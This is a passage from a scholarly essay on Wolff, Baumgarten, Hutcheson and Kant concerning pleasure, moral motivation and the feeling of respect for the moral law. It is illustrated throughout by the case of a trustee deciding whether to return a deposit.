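
1. A person perceives perfection in something, or seems to. Wolff thinks that a painting's perfection lies in its likeness to its subject, so someone who notices the likeness perceives the painting's perfection.
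2. This perception gives him pleasure.
3. The pleasure inclines him towards the thing. If he felt neither pleasure nor displeasure, his will would remain indifferent.
4. If he perceives the good distinctly, the inclination is will in the strict sense. If he perceives it confusedly, the inclination is a sensual desire.

Wolff is inconsistent about the second step. He sometimes says that pleasure arises from the perception, and at least once that the two are the same. Eggers treats the claim that they are the same as careless wording, because Wolff's example of the painting supports only the claim that the perception produces the pleasure.

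It is also uncertain whether Wolff thinks pleasure comes before the will. He describes a man who leafs through a book in a shop, thinks it contains useful things and so gets *Lust* to buy it. Eggers takes this to show that pleasure comes first. But *Lust* can mean either pleasure or an urge, and Wolff goes on to call this inclination the will. Wolff's statement that the will stays indifferent without pleasure or pain is better evidence for Eggers's reading.

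Wolff holds that we cannot distinctly perceive something as good without wanting it, and that a person who wants to do evil has mistaken it for something good. A trustee who keeps the deposit must therefore have misjudged what is good. Because Wolff links judgment and motive more tightly than Clarke does, it is hard for him to describe a person who knowingly does wrong. Clarke can describe a trustee who sees clearly that he should return the money but keeps it anyway.

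### Baumgarten on incentives

Baumgarten, a follower of Wolff, gives a more detailed account of how people choose in his *Metaphysics* (1739). In his view, to desire something is to try to produce a perception. A man who desires wine is trying to produce its taste. Baumgarten also thinks everything has a sufficient reason, so every desire must have a ground. He calls the perceptions that contain this ground "incentives of the mind" (*elateres animi*). The fourth edition, which Kant used for teaching, translates this as *Triebfedern des Gemüths*, and Kant later adopted the term for his own theory of respect.

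Incentives are either stimuli, which are obscure or confused perceptions of something as good, or motives, which are distinct ones. Knowledge is "moving" if it contains incentives and "inert" if it does not. Baumgarten can therefore grant Hutcheson's point about the man with no wish for stones, who knows a fact about numbers but perceives nothing good in it. But Hutcheson can still ask why perceiving something as good should move anyone.

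Baumgarten classes incentives as impelling causes, which only encourage an effect, whereas an efficient cause, such as a push, always brings it about. Suppose the trustee has a vivid but confused idea of the comforts the money would buy, and also understands distinctly why honesty is good. Each gives him some reason to act, but neither settles the matter alone. He counts and weighs the goods and evils he expects on each side, and chooses what he then judges better. This explains how someone can feel tempted without giving in. It also makes duty one consideration among others, which a large enough sum of money might outweigh.

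### Pleasure that can be mistaken

If pleasure is a perception of perfection, it can be correct or mistaken. Wolff can say that the gladness of the trustee who carelessly paid an impostor is false, because it presents the payment as better than it was. He can say the same of a malicious man's pleasure in other people's suffering, because it presents that suffering as good.

Burnet had asked Hutcheson for this kind of check. Boeker (2022) recounts in *Hutcheson and his Critics and Opponents on the Moral Sense* that Burnet felt "a secret uneasiness" in any moral pleasure until he was satisfied that it was reasonable. Hutcheson replied that reason also corrects mistakes of sight, yet nobody concludes that we get our idea of shape from reason. This is a good answer to the claim that morality must originate in reason, but he does not explain what makes a moral pleasure correct. Wolff says that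 the pleasure is correct if the thing that pleases us really is perfect.

Kant rejects this account of pleasure. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, he says that a feeling of pleasure expresses nothing in the object, only a relation to the subject. *More than a feeling* (Elizondo, 2014) illustrates this with the taste of a peach. Enjoying the taste means being struck by it and reacting to it, not representing it as perfect or as anything else. If so, the pleasure cannot be false, though the person may have false beliefs about the peach.

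A follower of Leibniz could answer that we enjoy the peach's perfection confusedly, without recognizing it, as we enjoy the order in music. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any pleasure in an object that shows no sign of perfection can count as a confused perception of perfection. The theory also has trouble explaining how someone can perceive a perfection without enjoying it. An honest man may see how well a thief has forged a receipt, with every stroke serving its purpose, and take no pleasure in it. Wolff would have to say that the man attends to a greater imperfection, the fraud.

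Kant thinks that even if pleasure were the perception of perfection, no one could learn from it what to do. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he argues that perfection in the practical sense is a thing's fitness for ends of some kind. In a human being, it consists of talents and the skills that develop them. We therefore need to know the end before perfection can guide us. A good memory and a cool head, for example, would make someone a better trustee or a better embezzler. Kant adds that if an end must first determine the will, the will depends on an object that the person happens to desire, and pursuing perfection becomes a form of pursuing happiness.

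Wolff might reply that a life is perfect when all of a person's actions serve one general aim, so no particular end needs to come first. But the man in Kant's original example has such an aim, his fortune, and keeping the deposit serves it well. Wolff also requires people to make the condition of others more perfect. This rules out many selfish lives, but it gives an awkward answer in the harder version of the case, where the trustee's family is in want and the heirs will waste the money. To explain why the trustee must still pay, Wolff would have to count honesty itself as part of perfection, which would assume a judgment about duty that the idea of perfection was supposed to supply.

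Clarke avoids this objection to the extent that fitness does not mean fitness for an end. But when he says that an action is simply fit, he needs to explain what this adds to saying that one ought to do it. Price accepts that no such explanation is possible, because the idea of right is simple. With his universal-law test, Kant tries to say more than this without first naming an end.

Kant nevertheless says in the *Groundwork* that, if he had to choose, he would prefer perfection to the moral sense, because it at least refers the question to pure reason, even though it doesn't settle it. He objects more strongly to the rationalists' account of motivation. Wolff had distinguished higher from lower desires by whether they come from distinct or confused perceptions. In the second *Critique*, Kant is surprised that otherwise acute men think it matters whether a pleasing idea comes from the understanding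 or the senses. A person who chooses by the pleasure he expects cares only how great it will be and how long it will last. Kant observes that the same man may return unread an instructive book he will never get again, so as not to miss a hunt. A trustee who returns the money because the perfection of the act pleases him is choosing in the same way, and he might keep the money on a day when that pleased him more.

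## Kant: pleasure that comes before the law and pleasure that follows it

Kant came to this objection slowly. In the 1760s he looked to Hutcheson to fill a gap in Wolff's ethics. Once he decided that feeling does not reveal the good, he had to explain what moral pleasure is.

### From the Prize Essay to the letter to Herz

In late 1762 Kant wrote his *Inquiry Concerning the Distinctness of the Principles of Natural Theology and Morality* (1764), usually called the Prize Essay, in answer to a question from the Berlin Academy. In its final section he considers what obligation is. Some actions are necessary only as a means, so they bind a person only if he has a certain end. Others are necessary in themselves, and Kant counts only these as obligations. He accepts a rule close to Wolff's, that one should do the most perfect thing in one's power. But one cannot tell from the rule alone which actions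 are perfect, so it yields no particular duties without further principles that nobody can prove.

Kant thought that feeling might supply them. According to Walschots's reconstruction in *Hutcheson and Kant* (2017), if the mere idea of an action immediately pleases us, we judge it good and can give no further reason for the judgment. A trustee who felt this pleasure at the thought of returning the money would know that returning it was good, and the rule of perfection would then require him to do it. Kant praised Hutcheson but did not commit himself to this view, and he warned that philosophers may be treating as unprovable something they could prove.

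Scholars disagree about how far Kant was ever a sentimentalist. In *Observations on the Feeling of the Beautiful and Sublime* (1764), he says that true virtue needs principles, because sympathy leads to right action only sometimes. Yet he describes these principles as the consciousness of a feeling of the beauty and dignity of human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality* takes such remarks to commit him to an unusual form of sentimentalism. Ware finds the clearest sentimentalist statement in an unpublished note from 1764–68, which traces the rules of morality to a special feeling. Even there, Kant may mean only that the feeling guides people in carrying out the rules. Walschots concludes that Kant never accepted a moral sense and used Hutcheson's theory mainly as a contrast to his own. Kant leaves the question open in the Prize Essay, which supports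 Walschots, but the *Observations* is harder to reconcile with his conclusion.

Kant later wrote that the year 1769 gave him "great light". Around then he gave up Wolff's view that the senses and the intellect differ only in how distinct their perceptions are, and came to regard them as separate sources of ideas. Walschots explains that this mattered for ethics because, if the two sources differ in kind, a concept can be confused and still come from the intellect. The obscurity of moral concepts, which Kant had complained of in the Prize Essay, was therefore no reason to trace them to feeling. In his *Inaugural Dissertation* of 1770, Kant assigned moral concepts to the pure understanding and criticized Epicurus for judging morality by pleasure and pain. He added that Shaftesbury, who had introduced the idea of a moral sense before Hutcheson, had followed Epicurus at a distance.

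Ware quotes a fragment from 1772 in which Kant writes that moral feeling "succeeds the moral concept, but does not produce it". Kant complicates this in his 1773 letter to Herz, where he says that although we cannot infer the highest ground of morality from what is pleasant, this ground must itself please us in the highest degree, because otherwise it could not move us. He therefore needed a pleasure that helps to explain moral action without being the reason why the action is right. Walschots (2024), in *Kant and Hutcheson on the Psychology of Moral Motivation*, argues that the two men's accounts of moral motivation have less in common than interpreters have thought, though Kant's position here may sound like a partial return to Hutcheson.

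### Enjoyment, moral feeling, the sublime and the beautiful

In section 39 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (*The Critique of Judgement* in older translations), Kant compares four kinds of pleasure. He asks what the mind does in each and whether we can demand that other people share the pleasure.

| Pleasure | What the mind does | Can we demand agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Receives a sensation passively | No |
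| Moral feeling | Acts, and lives up to what it is meant to be | Yes, through definite concepts of reason |
| The sublime | Contemplates nature with the help of reason | Yes, but only through the moral law |
| The beautiful | Reflects, with imagination and understanding in free play | Yes, without any concept |

One man enjoys the smell of a flower and another gets a headache from it. Neither is mistaken, because their senses react differently. If one of them calls the flower beautiful, however, he expects everyone to agree, even though he cannot prove it. Kant defends this expectation by saying that the pleasure we take in beauty comes from a harmony between imagination and understanding. Everyone needs these two powers to work together for ordinary knowledge, so everyone should be capable of the same pleasure.

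Moral feeling differs from both because it depends on a concept. Kant calls it a pleasure in "self-asserting activity". The trustee can feel it about returning the money only if he thinks of returning it as his duty, and he can share the feeling with others only by getting them to see that he owed the money. The pleasure in the sublime depends on morality less directly. Vast, shapeless scenery is frightening in itself, and we enjoy it only through an obscure sense that something in us is beyond the reach of nature. Kant doesn't assume that other people will feel this pleasure, but he thinks we may ask it of them because we may ask them to attend to their moral vocation.

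It is less clear what we can demand of others in the case of moral feeling. In the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), which appears in *Kant’s Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works*, Kant says that this feeling may vary greatly between people without affecting the law's validity. A trustee who returns the money with hardly any gladness has still done his duty. The two passages are compatible if we demand that others recognize the duty, which gives everyone the same ground for pleasure, but not that they feel equally pleased. Kant also thinks that people have a duty to cultivate moral feeling, so the trustee may still need to cultivate his.

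### The test of order

In the same introduction, Kant classifies pleasures by their relation to desire. Some pleasures, such as the pleasure in beauty, involve no desire for the object to exist. Kant calls a pleasure practical if it is necessarily connected with such a desire, as either its cause or its effect. When the pleasure comes first and causes the desire, the person has an "interest of inclination" in the object. When the pleasure can only follow a decision made by reason, it is an intellectual pleasure, and the person has an "interest of reason". Kant allows that an interest of reason can grow into a habitual desire. A man who has been honest for years, for example, may come to want to be honest much as people want food. Kant calls this habit an inclination, but a "sense-free" one, because it results from the man's interest in honesty rather than causing it.

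In the preface to the part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* on virtue, Kant uses this distinction to test whether a pleasure is pathological or moral. It is pathological if a person must feel it before he will obey the law, and moral if he can feel it only because the law came first. By "pathological" Kant means arising from sensibility, not diseased.

The test is whether the pleasure depends on accepting the law or the action depends on the pleasure. Their order in time matters only indirectly. The trustee may feel pleasure at the thought of paying the heirs while he is still on his way to their house. That pleasure is moral if he feels it because he has already accepted that he must pay, and pathological if he would turn back without it.

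The two halves of the test can classify the same pleasure differently. Suppose the trustee returns the money only because he looks forward to a clear conscience. He could not expect this satisfaction unless he recognized a duty, so the pleasure depends on the law. But he would not return the money without it, so his obedience also depends on the pleasure. Kant thinks this explanation of virtue is circular. Other pleasures fit neither half. The trustee may enjoy the heirs' surprise, which he could do without recognizing a duty, even though he would have returned the money anyway. It is therefore best to apply the test to a single action and ask whether the person would have done it without the pleasure.

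Kant leaves it unclear whether a person already feels the pathological pleasure or only expects it. Kolomý (2025), in *La facultad de apetecer kantiana y el caso del placer*, notes that Kant usually writes of expected pleasure, yet holds that moral action needs a present feeling, namely respect. It would be strange if ordinary desire could do without one. Kolomý suggests that the thought of a desirable object already pleases us. People who love strawberries do not want any after a heavy meal, because the thought of them then gives no pleasure. He admits that Kant never says this explicitly, but it makes the theory more coherent. On this reading, a present feeling moves people in both cases, but it comes first in ordinary desire and results from recognizing the law in moral action.

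### Why expected pleasure cannot give a law

In the second *Critique*, Kant argues that no principle based on expected pleasure can be a practical law. He sets out the argument in three theorems, which contain six steps in total.

1. A practical law is valid for every rational being, and necessarily so. Reason must therefore be able to recognize it without relying on experience.
2. Suppose a person adopts a principle because he wants some object, such as a fortune. What determines his will is then the pleasure he expects from having it.
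3. Only experience can show whether an object will bring someone pleasure, pain or neither. The principle therefore rests on experience.
4. Rational beings do not all enjoy the same things to the same degree. The principle can be a maxim for someone who enjoys the object, but it lacks the necessity of a law, even for him. This completes Theorem I.
5. Anyone who chooses in this way is choosing by how agreeable he expects the result to be. Happiness is the awareness that one's life is agreeable throughout. All such principles are therefore of one kind and belong to self-love, the pursuit of one's own happiness. This is Theorem II.
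6. If the object cannot be what makes a principle a law, only the principle's form is left, its fitness to hold for everyone. If there are practical laws, they must determine the will by their form alone. This is Theorem III.

Kant accepts that a moral person still wants things. He says that every act of will has an object, and that other people's happiness can be one. The trustee wants the heirs to have their money, but his principle must not depend on this desire, since another trustee might not care about the heirs at all.

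Kant denies that the pursuit of happiness could be a law, even though every finite being wants to be happy. "Happiness", he argues, is only a general name for whatever pleases each person, and what pleases even one person changes over time. When people do want the same thing, they may come into conflict. Kant recalls the pledge attributed to Francis I of France that whatever his brother Charles V wanted, he wanted too, when both wanted Milan. Even if all finite rational beings agreed about what pleases them and how to get it, Kant says, their agreement would still be an accident.

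This last point is his answer to Hutcheson, who thought that all human beings have the same moral sense. As Walschots explains, Hutcheson held that everyone approves of benevolence, and that people disagree about particular actions because education and custom have attached different ideas to them. Kant treats the moral sense as a feeling, which informs us only about ourselves, whereas a sense would inform us about an object. Hutcheson could reply that the moral sense does have an object, the agent's benevolence. But even if he is right about that and about human nature, rational beings that lack a moral sense could not use it to judge actions, and Kant wants a law that binds them too.

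The argument therefore depends heavily on its first step, that morality binds every rational being. A sentimentalist who doubts this can accept the rest of the reasoning and conclude that there are no practical laws. Kant sees this possibility, and says it would be better to hold that there are no such laws, only advice on how to satisfy our desires, than to call a subjective principle a law.

### Whether these pleasures are all of one kind

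Hutcheson would also reject the fifth step. He thought that the pleasures of the moral sense differ in kind from those of the body and last longer. Kant answers him, as he answers Wolff, that such differences do not matter to a person who chooses by pleasure. A man may turn away a beggar whom he would usually enjoy helping, because he has just enough money for a theatre ticket. Kant argues that the man could not compare these pleasures unless they differed only in degree. He likens the man to someone who wants gold to spend and does not care whether it came from a mountain or from river sand.

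Kant admits that some pleasures are more refined than others. The pleasure of developing one's talents is more in our own power than most, and it increases our capacity for enjoyment instead of wearing out. But it can move a person only if he is already capable of enjoying it. Kant imagines someone recommending a steward who has excellent taste and takes pleasure in learning, cultivated company and even helping the needy, but who will spend other people's money on these things whenever he can get away with it. We would think the speaker was joking or mad, because refined tastes make a man no safer to trust with money than coarse ones do.

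The example is convincing, but the argument from comparison is not. People can prefer one thing to another without measuring both by the same quantity. Someone who visits a sick friend instead of going to a concert may not expect the visit to be more pleasant. If Kant insisted that it must have promised him more pleasure because he chose it, "more pleasure" would mean only "what he preferred", and we would learn nothing about pleasure from his claim. Hume's remark that the pleasures of wine and music have little in common also counts against Kant.

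Kant can still make the weaker claim that a principle that depends on a pleasure, whatever the pleasure is like, will not bind a rational being who cannot feel it. This shows that such a principle is not a law, but not that everyone who acts on it acts from self-love. Hutcheson's benevolent man wants other people to be happy for their own sake, and he may give no thought to the satisfaction he will get. His benevolence may be an accident of his nature, but it isn't selfish. Kant can make his case against Hutcheson with Theorem I alone, and it is more persuasive without Theorem II.

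### Recognizing a duty before feeling satisfied

Later in the same chapter, Kant lists all the principles other than his own on which philosophers have tried to found morality. He groups Hutcheson's moral feeling with Epicurus's physical feeling, as principles that depend on the individual's own nature. He calls the theory of a moral sense more refined than the plain pursuit of happiness but equally false, and argues against it separately.

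Kant argues that people must recognize their duty before they can feel satisfaction at virtue or distress at vice, so they cannot derive the idea of duty from these feelings. Defenders of the theory, as he describes them, say that awareness of virtue brings contentment and awareness of vice brings distress. But a vicious man will suffer at the thought of his crimes only if he is already good to some degree, and a man who takes pleasure in his own right conduct is already virtuous. Someone who loses at cards may be annoyed with himself, but someone who wins by cheating must despise himself when he thinks of the moral law, even though he has made money. He could not despise himself for cheating unless he knew it was wrong.

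This argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that people discover their duties by noticing which actions leave them contented. When the trustee is glad the next morning that he did what he owed, his gladness already includes the thought that he owed it. The argument is less effective against Hutcheson, who held that the moral sense responds primarily to benevolence, often in other people. An observer can be pleased by a stranger's kindness without thinking about duty. Kant also says that the moral sense theory reduces everything to the desire for one's own happiness, which Hutcheson spent much of his career denying.

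Kant's argument, as it stands, fails against Hume, who holds that moral approval is itself a feeling. Hume can agree with Kant that the cheat must disapprove of cheating before he can be ashamed of himself, and add that this disapproval was also a feeling, which the cheat has when he considers such conduct from the general point of view. Kant has shown that the shame depends on an earlier judgment, but not that the judgment comes from reason.

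The deposit is a harder case for Hume. He holds that we approve of an action because of the motive behind it, and that this motive cannot originally be regard for the action's virtue, since that would already assume the action is virtuous. Such a motive is easy to name for kindness. For honesty about property, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds none that works well, since self-interest often favours keeping the money and benevolence sometimes does. The trustee in Kant's 1793 essay seems to return it simply because it isn't his. If this is the motive we admire, then he thinks of what he owes before he feels any approval of himself. Hume can answer that people set up rules of property for their mutual benefit, came to approve of keeping them, and taught their children to do the same. This would explain how the trustee's sense of duty arose from other people's feelings, but Hume would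 also be conceding that the trustee can now act on the thought of duty without first consulting his own feelings.

### The fact of reason

In the three theorems, Kant sets out what a practical law must be like if there is one. To show that there is one, he first connects the law with freedom. We do not perceive the mere form of a law through the senses, so a will that this form alone can determine must be independent of natural causes, and therefore free. Conversely, a free will cannot take its law from objects that it knows only through experience, so it must find its law in the form. Freedom and an unconditional law therefore imply each other, but this does not show that human beings are free or subject to such a law.

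Kant argues that we begin with the moral law rather than with freedom, because we are not directly aware of freedom and find only natural causes in experience. We become aware of the moral law as soon as we form maxims and ask whether they could hold for everyone. He calls this awareness a "fact of reason", meaning that it "forces itself on us" without being inferred from earlier knowledge or learned by observation. He considers it undeniable and thinks anyone can confirm it by examining how people ordinarily judge their own actions.

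Kant supports this with two cases. A man says that he cannot resist his lust when he has the opportunity. If he were to be hanged on a gallows outside the house as soon as he had satisfied it, he would find that he could resist. In the second case, his prince threatens him with the same death unless he gives false evidence against an honourable man. He may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could. Kant says that the man judges he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to, and so discovers a freedom he would not otherwise have known about.

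Critics object that this leaves the law unproved. The man's answer shows that he believes he ought to refuse, and perhaps that nearly everyone would, but it does not show that the belief is true. If he is mistaken about the duty, his awareness of it is no evidence that he is free. Sentimentalists can also explain why the belief is so hard to shake off, since strong feelings are hard to shake off too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant himself wrote in his notes that moral-sense theories explain well how people in fact judge actions, though they cannot justify those judgments. In 1797 he added that if only a feeling led us to ask whether our maxims could be universal laws, we would be following that test blindly, by instinct. A sentimentalist may reply that we do follow it that way.

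In Kant's defence, it is hard to see what a proof of the moral law could start from. If it started from something people want, the law would depend on their wanting it, and by Theorem I it would not be a law. If it started from freedom, we would first have to know that we are free. Kant ends the chain of justification with the awareness of a law, where Hutcheson ended it with the moral sense. Kant's account has the advantage that the law provides a test people can apply to maxims they feel strongly about.

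The appeal's force depends on whom Kant is addressing. A trustee who already believes he must return the money, whatever the consequences for him, can learn from Kant that he is committed to more than his own happiness. A sceptic who thinks this sense of duty is only the result of training will say Kant has assumed what he needed to prove. Both can accept that the trustee's gladness follows his recognition that he owed the money, but the sceptic will say this recognition was itself a feeling.

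## How the moral law produces the feeling of respect

Even if Kant is right that the trustee recognizes by reason that he owes the money, the trustee may still leave it in the drawer. Kant therefore has to explain how recognizing a duty can move anyone to do it. In the third chapter of the second *Critique*, on the incentives of pure practical reason, he answers that consciousness of the moral law produces the feeling of respect in anyone who has feelings and can be tempted.

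### The philosopher's stone

Kant told his students in the 1770s that ethics needs both a standard for judging actions and an incentive to do them, and he identified the incentive with moral feeling. Walsh (2024), in *Kant's Principia Diiudicationis and Executionis*, writes that Kant blamed the errors of earlier moral philosophy on confusing the standard with the incentive.

An explanation of how the judgment supplies the incentive would be the philosopher's stone. Kant could not say that the trustee first needs some other feeling, such as pity for the heirs, because returning the money would then have legality but not morality. Nor could he say that the judgment moves everyone irresistibly, because people often do what they know to be wrong.

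Scholars disagree about how much of his answer Kant already had in the 1770s. In the lectures he says that human nature does not allow objective grounds to move us, though habit can make up for this, and that moral laws would have no effect without a God who rewards and punishes. Many interpreters conclude that he did not yet think a moral judgment could produce its own incentive. Walsh replies that habit only strengthens a person's capacity to respond to such judgments. He points to a passage in which Kant says that if merely knowing an action to be good moves someone to do it, this moving power is moral feeling. The passage shows that Kant had the idea, but not that he could explain it, and in lectures from the same period he said that nobody would ever explain it.

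In the second *Critique*, Kant asks instead what effect the moral law must have on the mind when it acts as an incentive. He does not try to explain how a law can determine the will directly, a problem he calls insoluble and says is the same as how a free will is possible.

### Self-love and self-conceit

Kant's account depends on a distinction between two forms of self-regard, his name for all the inclinations taken together. Self-love is excessive fondness for oneself, and self-conceit is satisfaction with oneself. The man in Kant's original example shows self-love in wanting the money for himself. He also shows self-conceit if he thinks highly of himself for being shrewd and successful, whether or not he is honest.

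The moral law only limits self-love, by requiring it to agree with duty, and Kant calls self-love limited in this way "rational self-love". The man may go on increasing his fortune by honest means. But the law "strikes down" self-conceit altogether, because a person's worth depends first of all on a disposition that agrees with the law. Any claim to worth that the man makes before meeting this condition is unfounded.

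On the next page, Kant defines both terms again. Self-love is now the tendency to treat one's subjective grounds of choice as if they were objective grounds for the will in general. It becomes self-conceit when one treats it as an unconditional law. By these definitions, the man shows self-love if he assumes that wanting the money is a good enough reason to keep it. He shows self-conceit if he makes his own wishes the highest rule, overriding every duty.

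The two pairs of definitions do not quite match. Self-love is natural and acceptable within limits in the first pair, but it already involves a mistake in the second. Self-conceit also changes, from thinking too well of oneself to making a law of one's wishes. The two kinds of self-conceit are still related, since someone who thinks his wishes override everyone else's claims gives himself an importance he has not earned.

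Kant does not explain why people are prone to self-conceit. Ware suggests that we feel the demands of our inclinations first and repeatedly, so our own happiness is prominent when we deliberate, and we mistake that prominence for authority. He compares this to the moon, which looks bigger near the horizon even to an astronomer who knows that it isn't. The astronomer cannot help how the moon looks, but he can avoid concluding that it is bigger. If Ware is right, everyone has a tendency to self-conceit, but people are still responsible for giving in to it.

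### The steps from law to respect

Kant repeats himself a good deal in this chapter, but his argument comes down to five steps.

1. The trustee recognizes that he must return the money whatever he wants. This recognition checks every inclination that opposes it.
2. Inclinations rest on feeling, and Kant holds that a check on them is itself a feeling. The trustee therefore feels something like pain.
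3. The law also shows the trustee that his good opinion of himself was unfounded. When he compares himself with what the law requires, he feels humiliation.
4. His self-conceit had stood in the way of acting on the law. Kant says that whatever reduces an obstacle to an activity promotes that activity. So the humiliation also helps the law to influence him, and in relation to the law the feeling is respect.
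5. The law that humbles the trustee comes from his own reason. He therefore feels elevated as well, and Kant calls this side of the feeling self-approbation.

The second step needs an inclination that actually opposes the law. A trustee who has never wanted the money has nothing to give up, so it is unclear what would pain him. Kant thinks no creature can be wholly free of desires that might tempt it, but a merely possible desire causes no pain. Kolomý, in *Kant on Moral Feeling and Respect*, suggests that the displeasure is probably stronger when a person wants to act against duty, though he notes that Kant does not say so. This is plausible, and it implies that the displeasure may be very faint when a person has no such desire.

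The pain of a thwarted wish also cannot explain why anyone acts from duty. Ware gives the example of a driver who wants to speed but slows down when he sees a police officer. He dislikes holding back, but he feels this only after deciding to slow down, so the feeling cannot be his reason.

Ware argues that humiliation is different because it is a reproach. The trustee blames himself for treating his wishes as if they had the authority of a law. He could not blame himself for this unless he had been free to do otherwise. His self-reproach therefore also makes him aware that he can act independently of his inclinations, and this awareness elevates him. Kant says that humiliation on one side is elevation on the other, but he says less about why a humbled person should not simply feel crushed. Ware explains why, at least for people who think about their freedom when they are ashamed, though many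 think only about what they did.

In the fourth step, Kant compares respect to the removal of a counterweight. Removing a weight from one side of a scale makes the other side sink only if that side already holds some weight. Similarly, losing his self-conceit might leave the trustee dejected and idle unless the law already influenced him. The argument can therefore explain how respect strengthens the law's influence, but it assumes that the law already has some. Kant seems to accept this, since he calls respect a positive but indirect effect of the law on feeling. Scholars still dispute what the feeling then contributes to the action.

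### The man before whom the mind bows

Kant's best illustration of these steps begins with a remark by the French writer Fontenelle, who said that he bowed before a great man but that his mind did not. Kant adds that his own mind bows before a humble, plain man more upright than himself, however high Kant holds his head to remind the man of Kant's higher rank.

Suppose the humble man is the impoverished trustee of the 1793 essay, and a nobleman who has put off paying his own debts hears how he returned the money. The nobleman's self-love makes him want to spend his income on horses rather than on his creditors, and in his self-conceit he thinks his rank makes him the better man. The trustee's conduct reminds him of a law he has not kept. It also proves that people can keep this law, because the trustee did so when he had a much better excuse for breaking it. The nobleman can refuse to show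 his respect but cannot help feeling it. Kant says his respect is strictly for the law, which the trustee's example makes visible.

The nobleman would still feel respect even if he were as honest as the trustee, because he knows his own faults but not the trustee's. Kant observes that we respect people reluctantly. We look for some fault in them to make up for the humiliation, and we do this even with the dead. Animals can arouse our love or fear, and high mountains or the distances of the stars can astonish us, but we respect only persons.

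Talent is a partial exception. Kant says that Voltaire's ordinary admirers lose all respect for him when they hear of his bad character. A true scholar keeps some respect for Voltaire's talents, because his own profession makes it something of a law for him to imitate them. We never know how much of a man's ability is inborn and how much he worked for, but reason presents it to us as probably the result of work, and so as a reproach to our own idleness.

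The search for faults is good evidence that respect is partly painful, since nobody looks for relief from a purely pleasant feeling. It is weaker evidence that a law of reason causes the pain, because people also look for faults in acquaintances who are richer or better looking. Kant could reply that the trustee has nothing the nobleman would ordinarily envy, so the comparison must concern their honesty. A sentimentalist can agree and say that we approve of honesty by feeling, and that it hurts to find we have less of it than someone else.

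### Whether respect is a pleasure

Kant's descriptions of respect are hard to reconcile. He says that it is so little a pleasure that we give way to it only reluctantly, but also that it involves so little pain that someone who has laid aside self-conceit can never contemplate the law enough. Later he says that respect "cannot be reckoned either as pleasure or pain".

He makes this last claim because he thinks respect depends on the form of a law and not on any object. If pleasure means satisfaction with something we want, such as money or a good dinner, then respect is not a pleasure. But the trustee's elevation seems to meet Kant's wider definition in the preface, because the trustee finds that the law agrees with his own power to act on reason. So Ware counts the elevation as a pleasure. He also cites a more careful statement in the third *Critique*, where Kant says only that respect does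 not coincide exactly with the pleasure or displeasure we get from empirical objects. This claim is easier to defend because it allows respect to have both a pleasant and an unpleasant side without being an ordinary case of either.

Kant also seems to use the word "pathological" in two senses. He says that the unpleasant effect of the law is pathological, as every feeling is, but shortly afterwards he says that respect is practical, not pathological. Every feeling is pathological in the sense that it belongs to our sensible nature, but respect is not pathological in the sense of having a sensible cause. Kolomý quotes a later remark in the same book that an intellectual feeling would be a contradiction. Respect is therefore a sensible feeling with an intellectual cause, which is why Kant finds it so peculiar.

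### Why a holy will has no respect

Kant denies that God could feel respect for the moral law, because respect is an effect on feeling and so requires sensibility, the capacity to be affected in this way. Respect also removes an obstacle to the law, and nothing in God's will opposes the law. For the same reason, Kant says that God has no incentives, interests or maxims, since all of these presuppose a being that must be impelled to act because its choices do not automatically agree with reason. The moral law is a law of holiness for a perfect being and a law of duty for a finite one.

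Lack of feeling and lack of temptation are different conditions. Kant usually treats them together because inclinations rest on feeling, and he thinks inclinations set a finite will against the law. But we can imagine a creature that has feelings but is never tempted. Kant considers this possibility when he discusses the commandment to love God above everything and one's neighbour as oneself.

Kant argues that no one can command a person to like doing something. If the person already likes it, the command is unnecessary. If he does not like it and obeys only out of respect, his obedience conflicts with the liking that the commandment asks for. Kant concludes that the commandment tells us only to strive to like doing our duty. A creature that fully achieved this would do its duty gladly, without even the possibility of a desire to do otherwise. Its respect would have turned into love, and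 its virtue into holiness. Kant thinks no creature can reach this point, because creatures have needs, and the desires that come from them have physical causes and will not always agree with the law.

The trustee feels respect because he could have kept the money, so the feeling is not a sign of moral perfection. It also does not show that he is better than other people, since Kant says that the law makes even the boldest sinner tremble.

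### Whether anyone can know this a priori

Kant says respect is the only feeling we can know completely a priori, without relying on experience. He thinks we can work out from the moral law itself that it must produce this feeling in beings like us.

The argument assumes that a being has inclinations, that it is conscious of a law that opposes some of them, and that it feels this opposition. We know only from experience that human beings have inclinations. The last assumption is also open to doubt, since a man who runs to pull a child out of a river may put aside his wish for dinner without feeling anything about it. Kant can reasonably claim that a being with feelings and contrary desires is likely to feel the law as a constraint, but not that it must. It is harder still to show a priori that the feeling has to include elevation.

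Ware takes "a priori" in Kant's claim in an old sense, meaning "in advance of" particular experiences. On this reading, Kant describes what any rational being capable of feeling would experience, whatever its individual psychology. Goy, in *Immanuel Kant on the Moral Feeling of Respect*, goes further, saying that respect appears in the same way in everyone because reason produces it and it is always directed to the law or to a moral person. Kant says that the feeling is inseparable from the idea of the law in every finite rational being. But this supports only the claim that all such beings have the feeling, and he elsewhere allows that its strength varies.

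### Explanation or description

In the *Groundwork*, Kant denies that we can understand a priori how a mere thought, with nothing sensible in it, produces pleasure or displeasure. He argues that we learn what causes what only from experience, which connects one object of experience with another, and that pure reason is not an object of experience. He repeats the point in the incentives chapter, where he calls the influence of an intellectual idea on feeling "quite incomprehensible to speculative reason".

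Kant thus claims to know a priori that the law affects feeling, while admitting that he cannot understand how. These claims are consistent, because we can know that something happens without knowing how. But in the *Groundwork* he had also said that we can determine nothing a priori about any kind of causality, which seems to rule out knowing a priori even that reason has this effect. According to Ware, Kant avoids the difficulty by describing what consciousness of the law must be like for the person who has it, and no longer trying to explain the feeling from outside, as one event caused by another.

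Ware considers the objection that hardly anyone can remember being humiliated by the moral law and then uplifted by discovering his own rational nature. He answers that Kant describes an idealized experience and does not generalize from what people report. He also finds an everyday case later in the second *Critique*. Someone has wronged a man he dislikes, and only he knows he was at fault. Vanity, selfishness and his dislike of the man all discourage him from confessing, but he finds that he can disregard them and offer to make amends. Confessing is humbling, but he also becomes aware that he does not depend on his inclinations or circumstances, and he respects himself more for it.

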